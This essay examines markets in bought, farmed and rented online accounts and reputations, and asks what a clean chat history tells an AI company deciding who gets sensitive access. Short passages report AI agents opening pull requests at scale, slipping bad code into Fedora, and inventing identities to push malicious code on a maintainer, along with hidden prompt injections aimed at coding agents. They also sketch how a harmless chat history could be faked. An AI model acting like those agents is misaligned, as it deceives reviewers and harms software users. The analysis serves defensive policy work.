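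The same researchers found little correlation between an account's age and how long it survived after purchase, according to Krebs on Security (2013). But they left the accounts they bought idle, so this does not show that merchants were charging for nothing. The advantage of an old account should appear when its new owner starts sending spam, which the researchers did not test.

For a company that runs an AI assistant, this gap in the evidence matters more than the prices of famous channels. An account with a private assistant has an age and a record of use but no audience, and the audience accounts for most of the hundreds of dollars that sellers ask for a social media account. The markup for age would still apply to AI accounts, and the best available figure for it is one shop's extra $11.

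### What buyers do next

Cuevas and colleagues could follow accounts after a sale because YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, which stays the same when the owner changes the name, description and videos. They collected 4,641 channels from the marketplace between October 2024 and March 2025 and checked each one about every three days.

During those months, 1,024 of the channels, or a little over a fifth, were repurposed under a new identity. The researchers counted a channel as repurposed only if they found no link between its old and new names and its description did not mention its past. Half of the channels that changed their public names did so within about a month of going on sale. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from entertaining facts to political news and kept no trace of its old identity.

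Of the repurposed channels, 545 (53 percent) later showed what the researchers call policy-sensitive content, which covers subjects that YouTube regulates because people often abuse them. Political, news, medical or religious material appeared on 374 channels, and material about cryptocurrency, gambling or making money appeared on 286, with some channels showing both. A channel's earlier subject was a poor predictor of its later one, and even channels about food or motivation switched to policy-sensitive content.

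The researchers sorted channels by the titles and descriptions of their videos and did not check whether any claim was true, so the 53 percent does not measure fraud. They also included religion, which YouTube's rules do not single out, because it often appeared alongside politics. Many buyers had ordinary plans. For example, one sports channel became a musician's page, and an entertainment channel became a travel vlog.

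On average, the repurposed channels gained subscribers over the 12 weeks after the change, often substantially, with no sudden drop. The researchers could measure only total subscribers, so new ones may have hidden some departures, but the steady growth suggests that most people either didn't notice the change or didn't mind it.

About 85 percent of all the channels that had been for sale were still online after 200 days, with no statistically significant difference between repurposed and unchanged channels. There is no sign in these figures that YouTube penalized a complete change of identity, even though anyone could see the change by comparing a channel's old and new pages. YouTube may have punished some repurposed channels by cutting off their advertising income, which outsiders cannot see.

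Channels outside the marketplace also change identity. In a sample of 1.4 million channels, about 0.25% did so between January and March 2025. If that rate holds for the 68 million channels the sample represents, more than 160,000 changed identity in those three months. The researchers cannot tell how many of these had been sold, since an owner may also start again under a new name.

The posts that Beluri and colleagues collected make the accounts for sale look worse, but they are less reliable evidence. The researchers linked 3,769 accounts, about a third of those they could look up, to scam posts. But one of their scam categories was "engagement bait", which includes motivational phrases and requests to like or follow a page. The posts may also date from before any sale, so they may show how the seller attracted followers rather than what the buyer did with the account.

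Buyers may know nothing about an account's past. Miguel and Grégoire, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, traced several Spanish accounts that had attracted followers with divisive political content before their owner sold them. A local politician from the Vox party paid €200 for a Twitter account with 3,000 followers that had previously promoted the party, so he was buying an audience that already agreed with him.

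A small renewable energy company bought a Twitter account and a Facebook page from the same network, and learned only later that both had spread extremist content and disinformation. The seller had deleted the old tweets but left an automatic posting system running, so for a while the company's account kept posting the seller's Amazon links. Someone also opened a new account under the old name and blamed Twitter's censorship for the loss of the previous one, apparently to rebuild the audience.

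### What happened when Twitter shut down the stock

The most thorough study of this trade is more than a decade old. With Twitter's permission, Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, placing orders about every two weeks. The median price was four cents per account. Merchants delivered 70 percent of orders within a day and 90 percent within three days, and their prices hardly changed over the ten months.

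The merchants kept large stocks of accounts. Half of the accounts were more than 31 days old when the researchers bought them, and one merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days. Merchants lost little by waiting to sell, because Twitter mostly looked for accounts that were already sending spam. It eventually suspended only 8 percent of the accounts that the researchers bought and left idle.

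The researchers then used their purchases to find the merchants' other accounts. Automated registration left patterns in the names, the email addresses and the time taken to fill in the sign-up form. They searched a year of registrations for these patterns and identified several million accounts. In a typical month, the 27 merchants created 10 to 20 percent of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam, and at the peak they created 60 percent.

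Yet the merchants earned only an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from a year of Twitter sales. The researchers contrast this with the tens of millions of dollars that spammers and sellers of fake antivirus software made. For a customer in one of those businesses, four cents an account was a trivial expense, and any markup for age probably was too.

Twitter suspended the accounts in bulk in the spring of 2013. The researchers estimate that this disabled 95 percent of the accounts the merchants had registered, including ones they had already sold. Right afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 more accounts from the 10 merchants with the largest stocks, and 90 percent of them no longer worked. One merchant complained that every seller had lost his stock, and another posted a notice that Twitter accounts were temporarily unavailable.

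The market began to recover within two weeks. Of another 6,879 accounts that the researchers bought, 54 percent did not work when delivered. Krebs on Security reported that the bigger merchants were selling again within a few weeks, and that the patterns used to catch them were already going out of date.

The merchants did not raise their prices noticeably, but a working account became more expensive. At four cents per account, and without free replacements, one would have cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions and about nine cents two weeks later. The shutdown destroyed the merchants' stock, but they could still make more accounts. It should have hurt sellers of old accounts more than sellers of new ones, because a merchant needs a year to replace a year-old account but only a day to replace a day-old one.

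Twitter has changed its name, owner and defences since then, so the four-cent price is only of historical interest. The method is still valuable because the researchers bought accounts and, with Twitter's help, saw what happened to them, whereas later studies have mostly counted advertisements.

### How far to trust the prices

Most price figures in this trade are asking prices. On the marketplace they studied, Cuevas and colleagues found an average listing price of $5,400 and an average disclosed sale price of $731. They suspect that the public sales were mostly of smaller and cheaper accounts, so the gap does not show that buyers negotiate 86 percent discounts. The sales data are also incomplete, because only 1,590 of the 2,930 completed transactions they could see gave an amount, and other sales happen in private.

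Totals are even less reliable than averages. In the 2024 study, 345 listings priced above $20,000, fewer than one in a hundred, made up $38 million of the $64 million total in asking prices, or about 59 percent. Nobody knows whether any of them sold. These very high asking prices have much less effect on the median for each platform.

Some sellers deceive buyers. Eight of the 27 Twitter merchants sent the researchers duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell them the same 1,000 accounts three times. After the researchers bought the accounts, someone logged back into 10 percent of them, and about 6 percent were resold to another customer. In the 2024 listings, sellers described 185 YouTube channels as verified but linked to none of them.

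Advertised follower counts are also doubtful. TikTok sellers who gave a number claimed a median of 20,807 followers, but the TikTok accounts that Beluri and colleagues could look up had a median of one. These were different sets of listings, so the comparison does not prove that sellers invented the numbers, but it shows how little buyers and researchers can learn from listings alone.

Some sellers may have no account to sell. Malwarebytes' *Buying TikTok views or followers?* (2026) treats the sale of "aged" TikTok advertising accounts, often with a promise to replace any that stop working, as a scam in itself. Counting websites could also greatly overstate the number of sellers. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* described more than 100 identical sites, all created that month, that claimed to sell aged Google Ads accounts and could all belong to one operator.

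Figures for how many accounts the platforms catch may be too high. Beluri and colleagues reported that 19.7 percent of the accounts they looked up were gone, and credited the platforms' blocking efforts. But on most platforms they could not tell a ban from a deletion or a name change. Buyers often rename an account soon after getting it, so some of the missing accounts may have been sold successfully.

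Survivorship also affects what researchers see, because banned accounts don't reach the marketplace. Suppose a farmer creates 100 accounts at 26 cents each and the platform bans 80 of them within a year. The remaining 20 have cost the farmer $1.30 each, but a researcher who studies the listings will see no sign of the other 80. The $20 price for an old X account is therefore weak evidence of how many attempts it took to produce it.

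## Can a good record be manufactured?

People were manufacturing good records on shopping sites twenty years ago, for about thirty cents per rating. Others have since done it in online games and on code-sharing sites. Some records take far more effort to fake than others, and the reasons help show what a long history of harmless AI chats is worth.

### Ratings for a penny

On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and the ratings added up to a public score. Selling something worthless could earn a good rating as easily as selling a car. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for people exploiting this, and the university described their results in *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007). Between June and December 2005, they counted 6,526 listings from 526 sellers that seemed to exist only to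 generate ratings. Buyers bought 5,127 of the items, about 79 percent.

More than 80 percent of these listings had a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged sellers 30 cents to list each item, so they lost 29 cents on every sale. Brown and Morgan concluded that sellers accepted the loss because a higher score would bring better prices on later, larger sales.

One seller lost a total of $87.64 on 304 of these offers. After reaching a score of 598, the seller began to offer plots of undeveloped land, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. Every earlier rating had been positive, but the land brought no positive ratings. This does not prove fraud, because the buyers may simply not have left ratings. But the record cost little, since even the cheapest plot, sold at its opening bid, would have brought in about 25 times the seller's loss.

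Researchers call this weakness the value-imbalance problem. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) explains that a seller earns the same reputation from a small sale as from a large one, and can therefore be honest in small deals and cheat in a big one. Cabral and Hortacsu pointed out in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a 2004 working paper, that an eBay user could collect good ratings as a buyer and then use them to start selling, though paying promptly is little evidence that someone will ship what they sell.

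### Fake purchases on Taobao

By 2014, Chinese online sellers could hire strangers to give them good ratings. Taobao, China's largest marketplace for small sellers, gave a shop one point for each completed sale with a good rating. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) monitored five websites that arranged fake purchases for these shops.

A seller deposited the price of an item with the website, plus a commission. A worker then bought the item on Taobao, and the seller sent an empty parcel or nothing at all. A few days later the worker confirmed delivery and left the highest rating, which earned the seller a point. Taobao's payment service passed the worker's money to the seller, and the website repaid the worker from the seller's deposit.

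The commission averaged 28 to 38 cents, depending on the website, which kept a fifth of it. For physical items, other fees could more than double the cost of a point. Over two months, 11,130 sellers posted 219,165 of these tasks, and on every website a worker typically claimed a new task within five minutes. The researchers thought most workers were students, housewives and freelancers.

The workers needed their own Taobao accounts, which the websites sold for 20 to 50 cents each, depending on the account's age and purchase history. Workers were therefore buying aged accounts to create fake reputations.

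Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 of the shops and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen ones that had the same mix of ages and goods. The table gives their results for clothing shops, the largest group. The ranges cover six sets of shops, from those less than a month old to those less than two years old.

| Reputation points gained | Shops using fake purchases | Randomly chosen shops |
|---|---|---|
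| Median after one week | 6 to 8 | 0 |
| Median after four weeks | 22 to 30 | 0 |
| Top quarter after one week | at least 14 to 18 | at least 1 |
| Top quarter after four weeks | at least 50 to 82 | at least 5 to 8 |

The study's summary puts the advantage at "at least 10 times", but its detailed results put it at "up to 10 times", which fits the table better. The tenfold difference comes from the top quarter of each group. The median honest shop gained nothing in a month, so no ratio can be calculated at the median. Because each fake purchase itself added a point, the comparison shows how fast a shop could raise its score, but not how many real customers came as a result.

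Taobao penalised 89 of the 4,109 shops, or 2.2 percent, by resetting their scores to zero or closing them. That figure could be too low, because the researchers watched for only about two months and Taobao may have caught more shops later. It could also be too high, because the researchers had to qualify for one of a shop's tasks to identify it, so they probably missed the sellers who were choosiest about their workers.

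One of the five websites also sold points in bulk. It promised 251 points for $96 and 10,001 for $2,080, or 38 and 21 cents per point. Sellers had to hand over control of their shops while the operator raised their scores. The researchers could follow only 12 customers, all of whom received their points within a day. Their scores then stayed flat for the next 10 to 15 days, so there was no visible surge in real buyers. Taobao reset two of the 12 scores to zero within ten days. Twelve shops are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, but a sudden jump was probably easier to spot than a gradual increase.

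These figures are old, and Taobao's defences have surely changed, but fake orders have not gone away. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (2026) presents a detector that uses language models to look for suspicious patterns in a shop's transactions. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a campaign group, Osborne (2026) describes businesses on Amazon and Google Maps that openly recruit reviewers on Facebook and give them free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Singapore's competition regulator has accused one provider of supplying about 100 businesses with fake reviews, some written by AI and others by people recruited on Telegram, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

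### Running down a good name

Some sellers earn their ratings honestly and then stop caring about them. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked eBay sellers' ratings over time. A seller's sales typically grew by 5 percent a week until the first negative rating, then shrank by 8 percent a week. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

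The earlier version of the paper attributes part of this to sellers' effort. A seller with a spotless record packs carefully and answers complaints to protect it. After the first bad rating, the record is worth less and the seller puts in less work. A seller who has decided to leave has even less reason to protect a good name, and may take payment for goods they never intend to send.

An innocent explanation also fits the numbers, since a person whose business is failing will post parcels late without planning to cheat anyone. For a customer the result is much the same. Because the score adds up years of good service, it falls slowly and is most misleading in the seller's last few weeks. AI agents can be misled in the same way. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to be defrauded by a website that had already helped them.

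### Game accounts

In competitive online games, the valuable part of a record is usually a rank or a level. Boosting means paying a stronger player to raise it, often by playing on the customer's account. Some sellers instead play an account up to a useful level and then look for a buyer. In both cases the game records the matches correctly, but the customer did not play them.

Valve, which makes the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, has used players' records to keep cheaters away from other players. In 2016 it introduced Prime status, which let players who had linked a phone number and reached a certain level play mainly with one another. When the game became free in 2018, new players could pay about $15 for Prime or earn it by playing. Valve ended the free route in June 2021, saying that the benefits of free accounts had become an incentive for bad actors.

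When players could earn Prime status by levelling up, a cheater whom Valve had banned could skip the hours of play by buying an account that someone else had levelled. Now that Valve charges for Prime, each new Prime account costs a farmer money. However, farmers can still buy Prime and sell the account, and thieves have a reason to steal accounts with paid status. Valve's decision suggests that it found the level requirement too easy to exploit. Determining whether the trade in levelled accounts then shrank would require their prices and sales from before and after the change.

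Since 2017 Valve has also used a wider measure called Trust Factor to match players. It considers how long someone has played *Counter-Strike* and other games on the same account, and how often other players report them for cheating. Valve keeps the full list of factors secret, which makes the score harder to manipulate but also harder for outsiders to evaluate. Playing time is easy to accumulate, but the reports come from opponents, who have no reason to be lenient. Someone using a private AI assistant can also accumulate hours, but has no opponents who could report them.

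### Records of public work

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, displays each user's activity on a public profile, which employers and project leaders use to judge strangers. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes "reputation farming," in which people inflate their activity records by commenting on or approving proposals that others have already settled. Users can also give projects stars, which serve as a mark of popularity, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a black market in them. The 2024 paper lists several reasons for faking a reputation, including promoting a product, improving a CV and luring people into downloading malicious software.

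Writing code that a project will accept takes skill, unlike posting comments or stars, but an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun showed in February 2026 that it can also be done quickly. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, the agent's account opened 103 pull requests, or proposed changes, in 95 projects within two weeks of its creation. Human reviewers accepted several of them into important projects. The agent then emailed project leaders to ask for paid work and cited the accepted changes as proof of its ability.

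The accepted code seems to have been harmless and even useful. But project leaders have long treated accepted contributions as a sign of commitment, because each one used to take a person's time. That sign is much weaker now that an agent can propose seven changes a day. Agents can also use a record that a person built. It's FOSS reported in *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* that in 2026 an agent got bad code accepted through the account of a contributor to Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The account's owner blamed a stolen login.

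Account age did little to identify one group of attackers on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text that gives instructions to AI coding agents and classified 43 cases as attacks, such as attempts to make an agent reveal passwords. The attacker's account still existed in 35 of those cases. The median age of these accounts at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two were less than a month old.

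A rule that blocked accounts less than a month old would have stopped two of those 35 attacks. The accounts behind the other eight have disappeared, but even if all of them were that new, the rule would have stopped only 10 of the 43. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers running tests, and others may have used their own old accounts rather than bought or farmed ones, but a check on account age would still have missed most of the attacks.

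### The xz backdoor

An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust on xz, a file-compression tool included in many versions of Linux, and then abused that trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and code.

Jia Tan sent the xz project a first small change in October 2021, and more followed. These changes appear to have been harmless, even in hindsight. In the spring of 2022, two other people began emailing the project to complain that it was moving too slowly, and they pressed Lasse Collin, its unpaid maintainer, to hand it to somebody else. Collin replied that mental health problems had limited how much attention he could give the project, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The two complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so both people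 were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control.

By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after first contributing, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The attacker published their first official release the following March, and also became the contact for bugs that Google's automated testing found in xz. In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a backdoor hidden in files that looked like test data. On affected machines, it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

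A programmer named Andres Freund found the backdoor in XZ Utils about five weeks after its release and warned the makers of Linux systems. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Freund found it because of a fault in the software, not because he doubted Jia Tan's history.

The eBay seller's ratings came from one-cent sales, while Jia Tan's record consisted of skilled work on the program that the attack would use, and an expert had reviewed that work over many months. The record took so much effort that few attackers could have built one like it. But no one could tell from the work what Jia Tan intended, because a useful change is equally useful whoever writes it. The invented complainers also take less effort to produce now. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that in a British government test, an AI agent made up identities to press a project's maintainer into accepting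 malicious code.

### What makes a record cheap to fake

A clean record is useful evidence only if would-be attackers are less likely to have one than honest people. If farming accounts becomes cheap enough, a clean record could even count slightly against its owner, because attackers will maintain the records they need, while honest users forget their passwords or lose interest.

The cases suggest that the share of attackers who can get a good record depends on how hard the tests behind it are. The one-cent sales on eBay were easy and had little to do with selling land, and a computer counted them without anyone checking whether they meant anything. An attacker can build many such records at once at very little cost. Fake purchases cost somewhat more because each one needed another person. The xz attacker had to satisfy an expert with relevant work, which took years. Harder tests reduce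 the number of attackers, but those who remain are the most patient and capable.

The relevance of a test matters even when a service keeps separate scores for separate topics. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies the related problem of how a program should decide which of several AI agents to trust with a task. A single overall score for each agent is crude, but scores for each skill are unreliable when an agent has done few tasks of that kind. One solution is to let good work in one skill count a little towards the agent's score in another. The paper found that this also opens a "reputation-laundering channel", through which an agent can turn trust earned in one skill into trust in another.

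Suppose an AI company gave users one point in virology for each harmless virology question, and a twentieth of a point for each harmless question on any other subject. A user who asked 2,000 questions about spreadsheets would have 100 points in virology without asking about virology. The company could prevent this by giving no virology points for other subjects, but a real virologist who had just joined would then start with no points.

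### A history of harmless chats

Most of what an AI service knows about a user's conduct comes from the kind of test that is easiest to pass. The user asks ordinary questions, a computer counts them, and they usually have nothing to do with the dangerous question that might come later. The comparison with shops and code projects is an inference, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

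The best-supported point is that software can produce the history. An AI agent has already written code that human reviewers accepted, and an ordinary question about a spreadsheet or a holiday is far easier to write. Each question costs a tiny fraction of a cent to generate, and no one has to approve it. The websites that sold fake Taobao purchases needed a second person for every reputation point, and some sellers made workers leave a deposit because a dishonest worker could report them. A fake chat history needs no second person because the AI service will answer any harmless question from anyone. A long payment history is harder to fake than a long chat history because subscriptions cost money.

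It is less certain that the company would notice. It sees the full text of every conversation, the payments and the times of use, which is far more than Taobao could see of a parcel. Farmers who produce histories in bulk tend to leave patterns, as merchants selling Twitter accounts in 2012 did in their sign-up forms. But many honest people now let AI agents use these services for them, so a history that looks automated is weak evidence of farming. Someone who prepares a single account by actually using it leaves no bulk pattern.

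The least certain part of the argument is that someone would build up a history of harmless questions before asking a dangerous one. Jia Tan did useful work on xz for more than two years before planting the backdoor, but that is a single case and didn't involve chats with an AI. Some people who misuse AI are careless or impulsive, and their accounts may show warning signs early. A long clean history would therefore be evidence that a user isn't one of them.

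An AI company could test this with its own logs. It could take accounts that it banned for one serious misuse, ignore their last month, and compare the rest of their history with that of honest accounts of the same age that asked about the same subject. If the two groups looked alike, the company could learn almost nothing from a clean history about who was about to do harm. The test would miss misuse that the company never detected, and the people behind it probably prepared most carefully.

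A history on the relevant subject might be better evidence. Three years of questions about one laboratory's experiments, with the mistakes and changes of plan that real work involves, would be harder to invent than three years of questions about spreadsheets. But an AI model can invent experiments too, and the service cannot check from the conversation whether the laboratory exists. To find out, it would have to ask someone outside the chat, such as the user's employer.

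## Do people sell or rent out trust they earned honestly?

An employer can confirm that an account's owner works in a laboratory, but not that the owner is the person using the account. The owner may have rented it to someone else, in which case the good record is genuine, the identity check was accurate when the owner took it, and nobody reports a theft. The best evidence that established businesses do this comes from Facebook and Instagram advertising, where agencies have rented out accounts that Meta treats more leniently than others. People also hand over online shops and payment accounts.

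### Meta's protected advertisers

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series on fraudulent advertising at Meta that drew on four years of internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reports. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders, known as High Value Accounts, could get more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

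The two figures come from different documents and may count different violations, so they don't give an exact ratio. They still describe a form of history-based access, in which advertisers got more chances because of their past spending. Anyone who gained use of a High Value Account would probably have gotten those chances too.

The clearest evidence of renting comes from Meta's business in China. The Chinese government bars its citizens from Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise there to foreigners. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, pays them a commission of about 10 percent, and gives their accounts special protection. Meta's systems often take down a flagged ad immediately if it is on an ordinary account, but on a protected account the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. Meta staff wrote that the delay gave scammers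 enough time to reach a huge audience.

Meta also let the 11 agencies share these accounts with smaller agencies, which found their own advertisers. An advertiser could be two steps away from the company Meta had a contract with. Consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market concluded that buying accounts there was "trivially easy".

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested this in November 2025 by approaching three resellers and telling each one that his ads would break Meta's rules. Each one set up an account for him within hours for $30 or less, plus a share of the advertising budget. Two of the accounts came from leading Chinese partners of Meta, and Meta said the third came from a firm that was not an official partner. In the ads, Horwitz asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10 percent a week. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people.

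In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had quickly shut down flagged ads. This comparison is too small to show how much the protection helped, especially since Meta's systems may never have flagged the later ads. The test is better evidence about the resellers. They rented accounts with special standing to a stranger who had announced a plan to misuse them, and charged only a slightly higher commission.

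In May 2025, during a spike in violations, Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75 percent of that spending came from protected accounts. But most Chinese advertising goes through the big agencies, and if protected accounts also made up about 75 percent of legitimate spending, they would be no worse than the others. Reuters does not give that share.

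### How Meta responded

During the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent of the company's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new agencies. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta also reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies it had suspended. The newly approved agencies brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's safety rules. Meta stopped approving new agencies again in late 2024, but by mid-2025 banned ads had climbed back to about 16 percent of its revenue from China.

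When staff discussed the 800 accounts, one asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He said Meta had always meant the China team to be temporary and that its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners in 18 months. He also said the figures in the document about the 800 accounts were not final, and that Meta had removed "many dozens" of accounts as a result.

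Stone told Reuters that Meta already prohibited its Chinese partners from working with agencies abroad. Two of the three resellers in Horwitz's test were based outside China, and one of those two appeared in Meta's public directory of trusted partners. Meta deleted the directory shortly before the story was published and put the partner programme under review. Two US senators called for investigations, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, and the European Commission sent it a formal request for information. These actions were responses to the whole series on scam advertising, not only to the rented accounts.

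The ban on foreign resellers seems to have had little effect because Meta lost money by enforcing it. When Meta didn't enforce it, Facebook users who believed the ads lost money.

### Shops and payment accounts

People sell online accounts with good ratings by handing over the username and password, sometimes for thousands of dollars (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2018). A shop owner who is retiring or closing the business has a reason to sell, since the ratings are otherwise worth nothing to them.

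Amazon has long required sellers to get its written consent before passing their agreement to anyone else. According to the law firm AMZ Sellers Attorney, it widened the rule from 24 August 2026 so that sellers may not transfer any of their rights or obligations under the agreement or pledge them as security for a loan. A genuine change of ownership must go through Amazon and be documented. If the person running a shop doesn't match Amazon's records, Amazon may suspend the account or freeze its money. The firm sells help to suspended sellers, so it benefits from making the danger sound serious. But freezing money is a strong threat because Amazon holds the proceeds of a shop's recent sales, while an AI company holds at most some prepaid credit.

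In August 2025, Amazon's lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) announced that a judge in Washington state had ordered the operators of a network advertising fake reviews and fraudulent seller accounts to surrender more than 75 website domains. This was Amazon's largest seizure of websites, but it is weak evidence about honest owners, because fraudulent accounts may never have belonged to a real shopkeeper. The seizure also targeted brokers, and a shopkeeper who sells privately to an acquaintance doesn't need one.

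A bad record can follow an account to its new owner too. Taipei District Court's *113年度訴字第6989號* (2025) concerns two shops on Shopee, an online marketplace. Shopee froze both in July 2024 because police had issued a warning under the money-laundering law to the business's former head, whose name was still tied to the accounts. The new head said that she had registered the change ten months before the freeze and had passed Shopee's identity check in June 2024. The court dismissed her suit. AI companies worry about the reverse, where an untrustworthy new owner inherits a good record, but her case shows how an account can carry a new person's identity check and the previous person's history.

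Taiwan also punishes people who rent out payment accounts. In *115年度金簡字第123號* (2026), Taichung District Court sentenced someone to 20 days' detention for renting one out, with the option of a fine instead, and confiscated the proceeds of NT$4,170 (less than US$200). In *115年度金簡字第118號* (2026), New Taipei District Court imposed a suspended two-month sentence for the same offence and confiscated NT$13,000. These cases show that some owners risk a criminal record for quite small sums, though two cases can't establish typical prices.

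People lend their identities as well as their accounts. The US Justice Department prosecuted a Ukrainian man whose website helped overseas IT workers buy or rent "stolen or borrowed identities" for freelance job platforms. North Korean workers used the identities to get jobs at 40 US companies. CyberScoop reported that he had created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts and received a five-year sentence. The prosecution mostly concerned stolen identities, and there is no count of the borrowed ones. In a Justice Department announcement about similar schemes, officials said the workers typically rely on "witting and unwitting" third parties, so some helpers knew what they were doing.

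### The economics of selling a name

In Tadelis's model of the market for firms' names, customers cannot see a change of owner, and some bad owners buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain why good owners do not always outbid bad ones in this model. Only a good new owner can build up a reputation without help, so a bad one has a special reason to buy a name.

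*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models which firms buy business names with poor, average or excellent reputations. "Competent" firms can choose to work hard, "inept" firms can't, and customers see only an imperfect sign of a firm's effort. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average name and improve it. Inept firms do better by buying either a poor name or an excellent one, which they let decline. A firm with an excellent name has little left to gain by working hard, and customers will blame its first few failures on bad luck.

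Customers in these models know that names change hands, so they pay less for work done under a good name. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, call this dilution. They assume that each newcomer has a fixed chance of doing a job well, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average newcomer succeeds half the time. Those who succeed on their first job are more likely to be able, so their average chance of success on the next job is two in three.

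Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to a customer. Without any trade in names, the customer would pay about $67 for a firm with one success behind it. If random newcomers had bought half of all such names, the average chance of success among firms using them would fall to about 58 percent, and the price would fall to about $58. An able owner who had never sold a name would lose more than $8 a job because of other owners' sales.

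In the full model, owners get the lost income back when they retire and sell their own names. But the money comes later, so owners who prefer money sooner are worse off, and fewer people enter the trade. Marvel and Ye conclude that banning the sale of names makes society better off when entering the trade is expensive, while allowing it can help when entry is so cheap that too many low-quality firms join. They suggest this may justify US law, which generally forbids selling a trademark separately from the business behind it.

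One argument in favour of trade in names is that an owner close to retirement has little reason to keep working hard unless the name can be sold. Tadelis's *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* finds that a market in names can keep such owners working hard. Filipovich (2000) found that, in several model economies where buyers know little about sellers, trade in names did not improve what customers received and could make it worse.

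Hakenes and Peitz are more optimistic about sales that customers can see. Their example is a retiring German doctor who sells a practice. Patients notice the new doctor but tend to stay for at least one visit. After that visit, a good doctor will keep the most profitable patients and a bad one will lose many of them, so good doctors will pay more for a practice that has such patients. Good doctors therefore buy from good doctors, and the patients are right to stay.

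### When the provider is the one deceived

Like Tadelis's customer, an AI company that grants an access tier to an account can see the account's record but not whether the account has changed hands. A person planning one serious misuse resembles the inept firm in Mailath and Samuelson's model that buys an excellent name to use it up. Their result suggests that such people will want the most trusted accounts, although the model's inept firms are only bad at their jobs and don't intend harm.

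The optimistic results apply less well to someone who wants a few dangerous answers, because that person has no patients to keep. The incentive to keep working until retirement doesn't help much either. An approved user who hopes to sell an account has a reason to keep its record clean until the sale, but that only makes the account more useful to the buyer.

An AI company also cannot respond by paying a little less, as a customer can. If it learns that members are selling access, it can narrow what the tier permits or make it harder to join. Either response would dilute what honest members get, since they would face more refusals or more paperwork because others had sold their places. Joining already requires checks and evidence of real work, so the situation is closer to the trade that is expensive to enter in Marvel and Ye's model than to the cheap one, which favours a ban on resale. The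 case for a ban is stronger still because their calculation leaves out harm to outsiders.

In the models, deception harms the customers, but if someone uses a rented account to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital. Like Meta, the AI company gets paid no matter who uses the account, and its reasons to care are conscience, reputation and legal liability. These are probably stronger for a company selling access to an AI model that can write exploits than for one selling advertising space. But a company with a very large customer whose staff keep breaking the rules might still be tempted to tolerate 500 strikes.

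An AI company has an advantage over the customers in these models because it can inspect what an account does. *Identity Management and Tradable Reputation*, by Xu, Chen and Whinston, models an online market in which sellers can trade their reputations and an auditor checks their goods at random. A seller whose goods fail the audit doesn't get paid. With suitable audits, good sellers end up with the good reputations even though anyone may buy one, and more frequent audits can substitute for a harsher rating system.

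In that model, the audit takes away the reward for cheating. A company that reviews an AI conversation a day later can close the account, but the user already has the answer, so the review helps mainly against projects that need many answers.

### Who might sell a place in an AI tier?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members of their cybersecurity programmes from reselling access. The programmes are new, and the evidence that members might resell it anyway comes from advertising, shops and payment accounts.

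Suppose an approved security professional who needs money values a year's access at $3,000 and thinks that renting it out for a month carries a 5 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss is $150, so someone worried only about the account would be tempted by a larger offer. If discovery would also end a career worth $100,000 a year, the expected loss rises to at least $5,000. The penalty therefore needs to fall on the person as well as the account, which is one reason a verified identity is worth more than an anonymous good record.

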